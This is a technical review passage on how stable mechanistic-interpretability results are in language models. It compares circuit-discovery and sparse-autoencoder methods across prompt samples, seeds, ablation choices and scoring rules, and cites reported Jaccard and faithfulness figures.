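# Stability of discovered circuits and features across runs, seeds and method settings

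## How circuits and features are extracted, and where the choices enter

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers split a network into parts, propose what each part does and test the proposal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls these steps decomposition, description and validation. Much current work uses one of two kinds of part, circuits or features. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's components and connections that supposedly produces a given behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. A feature is a direction in the network's internal activations that supposedly carries a concept, such as percentages.

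Algorithms extract circuits and features, and the results often change when someone reruns an algorithm on the same network with different example sentences, a different random seed or a different setting. Stability is how little the results change. Following each procedure from start to finish helps show where an analyst's choices or random numbers can introduce variation.

### The network as a graph

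The networks studied are mostly transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and predicts the next token by giving every candidate a score, called a logit. Its layers contain attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons, which are small feed-forward networks), which process each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each component reads from a running total, called the residual stream, and adds its output back in. A component's input is therefore the sum of everything that earlier components wrote, so researchers can draw a direct connection, called an edge, from any component to any later one, however many layers lie between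 them.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 such edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model and the usual test subject for circuit research. That count depends on treating the three inputs of an attention head (its query, key and value) as separate destinations; merging them leaves 11,611 edges. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) surveys the options and notes that other researchers have used whole layers, single neurons or learned features as the nodes. Some also specify the token positions at which a component counts.

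What counts as a circuit depends on the method used to find it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as any sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task, and states that this definition is intentionally method-dependent.

### Prompts and ablations

Circuit discovery begins with a behaviour and a set of prompts that bring it out. The most studied case is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". The analyst pairs each clean prompt like this one with a corrupted prompt that has the same form but lacks whatever makes "Mary" the right answer.

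There is more than one way to corrupt the prompt. Miller and colleagues describe a method that uses three new names, drawn independently of the clean prompt. Hanna and colleagues change only the second "John", to a third name such as "Sally". A component that only records which two names opened the sentence behaves identically on both prompts in the second method, so it looks irrelevant there, while the first method can detect it. The prompts also vary by chance, because a generator fills a small set of sentence templates (15 for IOI) with random names.

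The analyst also needs a metric, a single number for how strongly the model shows the behaviour. For IOI, the usual metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is an alternative that works for any task. It measures how far the altered model's probabilities over all possible next tokens have moved from the original model's.

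The next step, ablation, is to replace a component's activation, or the part of it that travels along one edge, and measure how the metric changes. The replacement can be zeros (zero ablation), the average activation over some set of prompts (mean ablation), or the activation from another input, typically the corrupted partner (resample ablation). It can also be the activation that results from adding random noise to the token vectors.

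The type of ablation partly determines what the circuit explains, so changing it can change the circuit. Zero is an arbitrary value that a component may never produce in normal use, and both zeros and noise can push the network into states it never otherwise enters. Mean and resample ablation stay closer to normal activity, but Miller and colleagues stress that they remove only the information that varies across the prompts. IOI sentences all have much the same grammar, so these ablations leave a component that handles only grammar intact, and it is left out of the circuit. Zero ablation would remove that component's contribution, which might put it back in the circuit.

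### Scoring and cutting edges

In principle an analyst could test every edge separately. With a clean prompt $x$ and a metric or loss $L$, the effect of edge $e$ is

$$|L(x \mid \text{do}(e = e_{\text{corr}})) - L(x)|,$$

where "do" means that the experimenter forces the edge to carry its corrupted value $e_{\text{corr}}$. This takes one run of the model per edge per prompt, or roughly 32 million runs for GPT-2 small and a thousand prompts.

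Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, does the testing in a single sweep. It starts from the complete graph $G$ and works backwards from the output. At each edge it asks how much worse the remaining subgraph $H$ would match the full model without that edge, and it deletes the edge for good if

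$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{without } e}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau.$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence averaged over the prompts, and $\tau$ is a threshold the analyst picks. On a task where the model must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges.

ACDC's sweep is greedy. It never restores an edge, and each test depends on which edges it has already removed. If two edges back each other up, so that the model can perform the task without either one but not without both, ACDC removes whichever it reaches first and keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues list the visiting order among the settings, report one case in which it affected their results, and acknowledge that the algorithm is very sensitive to its settings and metric.

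Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much cheaper. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the experiment on each edge with a straight-line estimate from calculus. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L(s),$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts and $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt $s$. In words: how far the signal would move, times how steeply the loss responds. Two forward passes and one backward pass score every edge at once. The price is accuracy. On a task about completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between these estimates and the measured effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), although EAP still did well at recovering circuits that people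 had found by hand.

One cause of error is that the slope can be flat at the clean prompt even when the loss changes a good deal further along. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), the refinement by Hanna and colleagues, averages the slope at $m$ points on the line between the corrupted prompt $s'$ and the clean one, both written as token vectors:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(s' + \tfrac{k}{m}(s - s')\right).$$

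They set $m = 5$.

All these scores are computed on particular prompts, but a circuit is supposed to explain a behaviour in general. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, therefore take the quantity of interest to be an edge's expected score over every prompt pair that the task could generate. The analyst has only an average over a finite sample, and a different sample gives a different average. The analyst can also use the median instead of the mean.

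The analyst then decides which edges to keep. Some analysts keep the $n$ edges with the largest absolute scores, while Hanna and colleagues prefer a greedy search that builds up a connected circuit. Both methods turn continuous scores into a yes-or-no decision about each edge. If the edges ranked 95th to 105th have nearly equal scores, a slightly different sample changes which of them are included in a 100-edge circuit.

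ACDC and EAP are deterministic once the network, prompts and settings are fixed. Circuit researchers often use "seed" to mean the number that determines which prompts are selected.

### Testing a circuit

The last step measures faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the analyst ablates everything outside it. Hanna and colleagues score it as

$$\frac{m - b'}{b - b'},$$

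where $m$ now stands for the circuit's value on the metric, $b$ for the full model's value on clean prompts and $b'$ for its value on corrupted ones. With $b = 4$, $b' = 1$ and $m = 3.4$, the score is 0.80. The original IOI study reported the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers, which leaves out the corrupted baseline and would give the same circuit 85%.

Analysts can be strict or lenient about which edges they preserve when evaluating a circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish edge-level evaluation, which preserves only the selected edges, from source-level evaluation, which preserves every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. Source-level evaluation is the more lenient test, since it runs a larger subgraph than the one the algorithm found.

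Miller and colleagues identify six decisions in an ablation experiment: the level of detail of the graph, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, the replacement value, the token positions, whether to destroy the signal or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on its complement. Among the seven well-known studies they compared, no two matched on all six.

### Sparse autoencoders

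Heads and neurons have a drawback as units of explanation: many respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find better units. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the standard form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, an encoder turns the activation $x$ into a list of $n$ coefficients $z$, and a decoder turns the coefficients back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

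$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ are what the SAE learns, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients (the L1 penalty), which drives most of them to zero.

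The analyst chooses the width $n$, which is the size of the dictionary, and how sparse the code should be. For GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 entries, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 features, among other sizes, and for GPT-4 they went up to 16 million. With ReLU and an L1 penalty, $\lambda$ controls sparsity indirectly, and the penalty also shrinks every coefficient. TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted instead, keeps the $k$ largest coefficients, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. Later variants include BatchTopK, which also keeps only the largest activations, and JumpReLU, which learns a separate cut-off for each feature. The analyst also chooses the layer to read from, the training text and its length, and the measures against dead features, which stop activating during training. Without these measures, up to 90% of the features can stop activating.

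Unlike EAP, SAE training needs random numbers even when the data are fixed, because the starting weights are random. The loss has many local minima, and the starting point influences which one the training ends in. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), the seed controls only these starting weights, and the runs learned different features even though they all saw the same text in the same order. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), the seed also determines which text samples are used for training and evaluation, so a "seed effect" can mean different things in different papers.

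### Measuring agreement

For circuits the common yardstick is the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If two circuits of 100 edges share 80, they contain 120 distinct edges between them, so their Jaccard index is 80/120 = 0.67. That is lower than the "80% shared" most people would quote. The index is also lower when circuits differ in size, so a 50-edge circuit contained in a 100-edge one scores 0.5. Chance agreement is negligible, since two random sets of 100 edges from GPT-2 small's 32,491 would share about 0.3 of an edge on average. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average index of 0.8 across resampled datasets as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, which for 100-edge circuits means sharing about 89 edges.

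SAE features have to be matched before they can be compared, because they have no fixed order. Feature 12 in one SAE may correspond to feature 6,024 in another. Researchers pair features by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. One-to-one matching uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest average similarity in which no feature appears twice. Nearest-neighbour matching gives each feature its closest counterpart and allows repeats. Suppose features $a_1$ and $a_2$ both resemble $b_1$, with cosines of 0.9 and 0.8, and neither resembles anything else. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both with $b_1$, while one-to-one matching pairs $b_1$ with $a_1$ and leaves $a_2$ with a poor match.

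Two features are commonly counted as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees or less. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so 0.7 is far above chance but well short of identity. Paulo and Belrose count a match only if the encoder weights and the decoder weights both give the same partner, with a cosine above 0.7 in each case. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) match features to their nearest neighbours by decoder direction, then record the share of other runs in which each feature has a match. When they switched to Hungarian matching, the set of matched features was almost the same (a Jaccard index of 0.978), so the choice of matching rule seems to matter little in practice.

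### Repeatable, robust, correct

High agreement on these measures can support claims of different strength. A result is repeatable if the same procedure with the same settings produces it again after new random draws of prompts or starting weights. It is robust if it holds under other settings that a competent analyst could have defended. It is correct if the circuit or features describe what the network computes.

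Other sciences make similar distinctions. The Turing Way, a handbook on research practice, calls a result reproducible if the same analysis of the same dataset consistently produces it, and defines "robust" separately. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently reanalysed the original data behind one claim for each of 100 published studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original study within a set tolerance.

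A method can easily be repeatable and wrong. An algorithm that always returned the first 100 edges in alphabetical order would score a perfect Jaccard index across runs. Real methods can have milder versions of this fault. The IOI circuit includes "negative" heads, which push the model away from the right answer. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC missed these heads when it optimised the logit difference, and recovered them with KL divergence only at very small thresholds. Over a good range of settings, runs could therefore agree with each other while all missing the negative heads.

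Disagreement between circuits is just as hard to interpret, because if a network has redundant pathways, two circuits that share few edges might both accurately describe how it can do the task. Méloux and colleagues therefore separate instability, which anyone can measure by rerunning a method, from non-identifiability, where even unlimited data would not single out one circuit. Instability is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it, since some of the variation may come from small samples or crude approximations that better methods could fix. It is still unsettled whether repeatability and robustness are any reason to think an explanation is correct.

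## Rerunning circuit discovery on new samples of prompts

The most direct way to test a circuit's stability is to repeat the search with new prompts or a new seed, keeping the network, method and settings the same, and compare the two circuits. Any difference between them comes from the prompts or from randomness in the search.

### How much one edge varies

The effects of individual edges vary across prompts even before anyone selects a circuit. Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of every edge in GPT-2 small exactly, by patching in its corrupted value on each prompt separately. They used IOI and Greater-Than, the task in which the model must complete a span of years with a later year. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With that much variation, an edge that shifts the logit difference by 0.10 on average would typically shift it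 by between 0.05 and 0.15, depending on the prompt. These measurements involve no approximation, so the spread comes from the network and the prompts.

EAP's estimates had smaller means and standard deviations than the exact effects, but the means shrank more, so the relative spread grew. The standard deviation of the estimates often exceeded their mean.

An average score can be reliable even when scores vary widely across prompts, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. With 100 independent prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of 5% of the mean, and a standard deviation equal to the mean gives 10%. Most of the instability arises in the next step, when the analyst turns the scores into a circuit.

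### How a cut-off amplifies noise

Suppose the analyst keeps every edge whose average score exceeds some cut-off. An edge whose true average is exactly at the cut-off is kept about half the time, however many prompts there are. An edge is kept 90% of the time if its true average is about 1.3 standard errors above the cut-off. With 100 prompts, that is about 7% above the cut-off if the standard deviation across prompts is half the mean, and about 15% if it equals the mean. Edges closer to the cut-off than that are often kept in some runs and dropped in others.

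Now suppose that 200 edges each have an independent 0.5 chance of entering a run, and that no other edge ever does. Each run returns about 100 edges. Two runs share about 200 × 0.25 = 50 of them, and about 200 × 0.75 = 150 appear in at least one run, so the expected Jaccard index is near 0.25/0.75 = 0.33. If the chance is 0.9 instead, the runs share about 162 edges out of 198, for an index of about 0.82. In general, for an entry probability $p$,

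$$J \approx \frac{p^2}{1-(1-p)^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}.$$

Very different situations can produce the same index. If 80 edges appear in every run and 40 others each appear half the time, two runs share about 90 of the 110 edges found in either one, which again gives 0.82. Most of this circuit is stable, whereas in the other case every edge is slightly doubtful. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst has to check how often each edge appears. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all edges as equally important, and that a weighted one might reveal a stable core.

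### One hundred bootstrap samples

Méloux and colleagues tested real circuits with the bootstrap, a standard way to imitate fresh samples when there is only one dataset. It draws prompts at random with replacement until the new set is as large as the original, so some prompts appear several times and, in a large dataset, about 37% never appear. They made 100 such sets per task, ran the whole discovery pipeline on each, and compared the resulting EAP-IG circuits in pairs. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement (SVA). The models were GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, one of them fine-tuned to follow instructions.

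The mean Jaccard index was 0.561 with bootstrap samples, which is roughly what the formula above gives if every edge has a 72% chance of entering a run. The mean was 0.790 with newly generated datasets and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts.

The averages hide large differences. Méloux and colleagues list eight of the nine combinations of model and task. They did not paraphrase the SVA prompts, which are very simple. The last column gives the circuit error under the bootstrap, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's.

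| Task | Model | Jaccard, bootstrap | Jaccard, new datasets | Jaccard, paraphrases | Circuit error, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
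| SVA | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 |
| SVA | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 |
| SVA | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 |

The perfect score in the bottom row is probably trivial, because elsewhere in the paper GPT-2 small's SVA circuit consists of a single edge under most settings. Without that row, the bootstrap mean drops to 0.50. The three headline means also cover different sets of tasks. On the five combinations with all three results, the means are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

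Circuits agree more across new datasets than across bootstrap samples. This is odd, because the bootstrap is supposed to estimate how much results would vary across fresh samples of the same size, so the two indices should be similar. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than to sampling noise. But the circuit error for Llama-3.2-1B on IOI is also 0.66 under the bootstrap and 0.15 with new datasets, a larger difference than resampling alone should produce. More likely, the two experiments started from prompts that differ in number or kind, in which case the gap between 0.56 and 0.79 is weak evidence about the effect of wording.

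Méloux and colleagues also conclude that stability falls as models grow. The evidence is weak, since they tested only two model sizes and some of the Llama circuits are poor. On IOI, the Llama circuits' outputs differ from the full model's on about two thirds of prompts, so the circuits' instability may have little to do with any mechanism the model uses. These circuits also have only about seven edges under the default settings. Replacing one edge of seven lowers the Jaccard index to 0.75, and replacing two lowers it to 0.56.

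Méloux and colleagues recommend running at least 100 bootstrap resamples, publishing the mean pairwise Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error, and adding a caveat about the circuit's structure if the mean is not above 0.8. They give no derivation for this threshold, and of the eight combinations, only the one with a one-edge circuit reaches it. The threshold is also stricter for small circuits. A seven-edge circuit falls below 0.8 if one edge is replaced, whereas a 100-edge circuit can have 11 edges replaced and stay above it. Publishing the index seems sound, but using the same threshold for circuits of every size does not.

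### A more exact score

If part of the variation comes from crude scoring, a better score should reduce it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose one, which they call conductance-based EAP (CEAP). Like EAP-IG, it moves the input in $K$ small steps from the corrupted prompt $x^0$ to the clean prompt $x^K$ and records the slope of the metric $M$ at each step. The two methods differ in how they weight the slopes. For one entry $a$ of the activation that an edge carries,

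$$I_{\text{EAP-IG}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a} \cdot \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}, \qquad I_{\text{CEAP}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\bigl(a^{k+1} - a^k\bigr).$$

An edge's score is the sum over its entries. EAP-IG weights every slope equally, as if the activation moved the same distance at every step. In a nonlinear network that distance varies, so CEAP weights each slope by the distance the activation moves in that step.

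Wu and colleagues give a small example in which the difference reverses a ranking. Two branches add up to an output while the input moves from 0 to 3 in three equal stages. The activation in branch 1 moves by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, and the output responds to it with slopes of 1, 0 and 1, so branch 1 contributes 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3. The activation in branch 2 moves by 1 in each stage with a constant slope of 1/3, so branch 2 contributes 1. The EAP-IG score multiplies total movement by average slope, which gives 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9 for branch 1 and 3 × 1/3 = 1 for branch 2. The paper prints both scores three times too large, but this doesn't change their order. EAP-IG therefore ranks the less important branch first. The CEAP scores are 2/3 and 1, which equal the branches' contributions.

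Wu and colleagues prove that when a function is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches in the same order as exact patching, while EAP-IG may not. Transformers only partly fit that description, because the residual stream is a sum but later layers process it nonlinearly. Once the analyst ablates the edges outside the circuit, the remaining activations also no longer follow the path along which CEAP scored them. Wu and colleagues give this as a reason why CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful than EAP-IG's.

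They did find CEAP's circuits more stable than EAP-IG's. From about 10,000 prompts per task, they drew four samples of 1,000, ran both methods on each sample with 200 steps, and computed the six pairwise Jaccard indices between the resulting circuits at a range of circuit sizes. They did this separately for each prompt template on IOI, SVA and Greater-Than, in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much. The paper shows these results only as curves and does not state the average gain.

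The theorem alone does not explain the gain, because a score can rank edges correctly on average and still vary a lot between samples. Wu and colleagues believe that EAP-IG behaves like a noisy version of CEAP. This is plausible, but they do not test it separately. Even a perfect score would not remove the spread that Méloux and colleagues measured with exact patching.

### Different templates, different circuits

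Wu and colleagues ran each template separately because they had found that the template affects the circuit. They took 1,000 prompts from one task, written in different templates, and used CEAP to find a circuit for each prompt. For GPT-2 small on SVA, the circuits fell into two groups that shared almost nothing with each other, while circuits within a group overlapped substantially. If noise in single prompts were the main cause of the differences, circuits within a group would disagree as well. They report template effects on all three tasks, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The IOI evidence for GPT-2 small is weaker, because even circuits of 6,000 edges, nearly a fifth of the network, did not reach the target faithfulness.

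Two of their SVA prompts suggest why this might happen. After "The teachers the parent", the next verb must agree with "parent". After "The senators like to watch television shows and", it must agree with "senators". Both count as subject–verb agreement, but a network could handle the first by checking the last word, which would not work for the second. The circuits for these prompts had 754 and 712 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.126, which means they shared about 164 edges. Chance would give about 17, so the circuits are very different but not unrelated. When Wu and colleagues ran the first prompt through the circuit they had found on the second, the model ranked the wrong verb form above the right one. When they ran the second prompt through the first prompt's circuit, the model still ranked the right form higher, by most of its original margin.

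Pooling templates can therefore mix mechanisms. For example, half the prompts might use template A and half template B, with a separate circuit for each. One edge could have an effect of 1.0 on A prompts and none on B prompts, and another an effect of 0.9 on B prompts and none on A prompts. Their averages would be 0.50 and 0.45. If a sample contained 45% A prompts instead, the averages would be 0.45 and 0.495, and the ranking would flip. A deviation of five percentage points is common with 100 randomly drawn prompts. The average effects of all the edges in one template's circuit also rise and fall together, so a whole block of them can cross the cut-off at once. This might help explain why the Jaccard indices that Méloux and colleagues computed for GPT-2 small sometimes cluster around several values. They mention two possible explanations, distinct circuits and a few borderline edges.

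The template result seems to conflict with the paraphrase experiment of Méloux and colleagues, in which circuits overlapped by 0.80 on average. The results may differ partly because the paraphrase experiment left out SVA, the task on which Wu and colleagues show the clearest split. Méloux and colleagues also averaged scores over whole datasets. If every dataset contains a similar mixture of templates, the pooled circuit can be quite stable even though it does not describe how the model handles any single template.

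Wu and colleagues also tested small transformers trained to write code, including some trained with most weights forced to zero in the hope of producing simpler circuits. On the task of closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, circuits from different templates had a mean Jaccard index of 0.37 in an ordinary model and 0.31 in the sparse model closest to it in performance. Each circuit contained about 5% of the edges, so random circuits of the same size would have an index of about 0.03. The templates appear to share a good part of their circuits, and sparsity did not increase the overlap.

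Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. Under that definition, however, finding the same circuit throughout a task is no longer a discovery. They concede that there is no principled way yet to tell in advance which templates belong together.

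The prompts also affect how faithful a circuit appears. For one SVA template, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit of about 826 edges for each prompt. Most of these circuits had faithfulness scores close to the perfect score of 1, but one was off by about 20. The faithfulness formula divides by the full model's response to the change of prompt, so a small absolute error is greatly magnified when that response is near zero. Wu and colleagues recommend summing the responses over all prompts before dividing, so that a few such prompts cannot dominate the result.

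### Nested circuits and restarted searches

The Jaccard index can also be low when a larger circuit contains every edge of a smaller one, because the two differ in size. Containment, the share of the smaller circuit's edges that also appear in the larger one, would be 1 in that case.

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) reports both measures. The method repeatedly cuts low-scoring edges and trains a low-rank adapter, a small add-on to the network, so that the remaining circuit reproduces the original model's outputs. Senthil Kumar ran it with three seeds on four tasks and eight models. The prompts were the same for every seed, but each seed had its own adapter, so the network was not strictly fixed. Each attention head is a separate component in the graph. The table gives the median over pairs of seeds, and the last column compares the Jaccard index with that of random circuits of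 the same sizes.

| Task | Containment | Jaccard index | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.93 | 0.53 | 205 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.89 | 0.68 | 59 |
| Induction (continuing a repeated pattern) | 0.95 | 0.83 | 243 |
| Completing Python documentation | 0.94 | 0.76 | 45 |

Only induction would count as stable by the 0.8 standard, but about 90% or more of the smaller circuit typically reappears in the larger one. The circuits differ mainly in how far they were pruned. On IOI in a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the three circuits ranged from 8 to 267 edges. Even if the smallest lay entirely inside the largest, their Jaccard index would be only 0.03. Accuracy often stays flat while the method removes edges, so small chance differences can determine where it stops. In a separate check on a coarser graph, Senthil Kumar repeated 23 runs with the same seed. Most reproduced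 exactly, but one circuit had 18 edges in the first run and 67 in the repeat.

Containment has the opposite bias, since a large enough circuit contains almost any smaller one. A containment score is informative only alongside the circuit sizes and the score expected by chance. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing circuits of equal size.

In those runs the seed affected the adapter's training, whereas *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) kept everything fixed except the search. The network is a published simulation of the neurons that control walking in a fly, not a language model, but the problem is much the same. The simulation has 4,604 neurons. The search must keep the 145 that receive the stimulus or drive the muscles, and it looks for the fewest others that preserve the walking rhythm. Earlier work had found that three others are enough. The search tries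 to remove neurons in large groups, and when a removal destroys the rhythm, it splits the group and tries the parts.

Three of the seven seeds produced exactly the published trio, and two produced a trio with one member replaced. The other two got stuck with 319 and 4,046 neurons still in the circuit. Both had used less than half of their allotted simulations, so allowing more would not have helped.

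The two trios share two of four distinct neurons, for a Jaccard index of 0.5. With the 145 compulsory neurons included, the circuits share 147 of 149, for an index of 0.99. Mahdavi and colleagues then retested both circuits at higher numerical precision on 32 new draws of the simulation's parameters. The published trio lowered the rhythm score by 0.017 on average and the alternative by 0.078, so only the published trio qualifies if the permitted loss is 0.05, but both qualify if it is 0.10.

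### What resampling can detect

If sampling error causes the disagreement, larger samples should raise the overlap between runs towards 1, because fewer edges will score so close to the cut-off that sampling error could change whether they are included. If the prompts engage several mechanisms, overlap should be high within each group of prompts and low between groups, as Wu and colleagues found for SVA. Adding more prompts from the same mixture would then make the pooled circuit easier to reproduce but would not remove the differences between groups.

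Neither test can show whether the network has a unique circuit for the behaviour. If an analyst ran EAP-IG on unlimited prompts, every edge would have a fixed average score, and every run would return the same circuit unless edges tied at the cut-off. This would happen even if other circuits worked equally well, because the method always takes the edges with the highest scores.

Restarting a search at random can reveal a little more, because it sometimes finds a working alternative, as it did in the fly simulation. But if the seeds had all agreed, an alternative could still have existed. The neurons that Mahdavi and colleagues searched form about 15 billion possible trios, and they don't claim that the published one is unique.

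## Changing the ablation, the scoring method and the threshold

Rerunning a search on new prompts shows whether a method gives the same result when only the prompts change. Analysts also have to choose an ablation, a scoring method, a metric and a threshold, and two competent analysts may choose differently. Several studies have varied these choices. Some took a published circuit and changed only the test, while others changed the search and compared the circuits it returned.

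### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

Miller and colleagues started this line of work by retesting circuits that others had published. The original IOI study ablated whole heads outside its circuit by replacing them with mean activations, and it distinguished between token positions. Tested this way, the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference.

Ablating edges instead of heads raised the score substantially. With token positions still specified, the median went well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This is worrying because the original study described its circuit in terms of edges and positions, so this test should match its hypothesis best. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only for heads. Ablating at every token position also lowered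 the scores. With some combinations of settings they fell below 0%, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name.

A circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5/2.5 = 100%. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%)/2 = 137.5%. On the IOI prompts, Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher scores the second way. Scores also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean activations.

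The ablation can change the baseline as well. In one task, a model recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean-ablating the whole model gives an accuracy of about 33%, as expected from guessing. Resample ablation gives 0%, because the replacement activations come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. An accuracy of 20% would therefore be below the baseline with mean ablation but a partial success with resample ablation.

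Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) give more recent figures for several circuits in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. Their score is 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for the full model. They used mean, resample and optimal ablation. Optimal ablation replaces components with constants optimised to keep the output close to the full model's. One of the methods they tested, Edge Pruning, uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep.

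| Task | Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Found by hand, 26 heads | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| IOI | ACDC, 402 edges | 1.17 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| IOI | EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| IOI | Edge Pruning, 256–268 edges | 1.49 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Python documentation | Found by hand, 8 heads | 1.02 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Python documentation | ACDC, 129 edges | 0.73 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
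| Python documentation | EAP-IG, 500 edges | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.04 |

Changing the ablation changes the ranking of the circuits as well as their scores. On IOI, the Edge Pruning circuits have the scores furthest from 1 under mean ablation and closest to 1 under resample ablation. On the documentation task, the circuit found by hand is the best of the three under mean ablation and the worst under resample ablation. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Zhang and colleagues chose the sizes of the EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits by requiring a resample score of at least 0.85 on validation prompts. This selection could explain why these circuits do well under resample ablation, but not why their mean-ablation scores range from 0.65 to 1.49.

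Circuits can fail completely under an ablation other than the one used to find them. Senthil Kumar found all circuits with resample ablation and then tested them under other ablations. Under mean ablation, documentation circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B had an accuracy of 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B reached 0.92. Sensitivity to the choice of ablation seemed to grow with the number of ablated edges, which would make small circuits the most sensitive.

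### What zero and mean ablation measure

Miller and colleagues argue that some of these differences are legitimate, because the ablation partly defines the task. Their clearest evidence comes from Tracr models, tiny transformers compiled from a known algorithm rather than trained. One such model outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". It has an edge from the input to an attention head, and the only information the model uses from this edge is each token's position.

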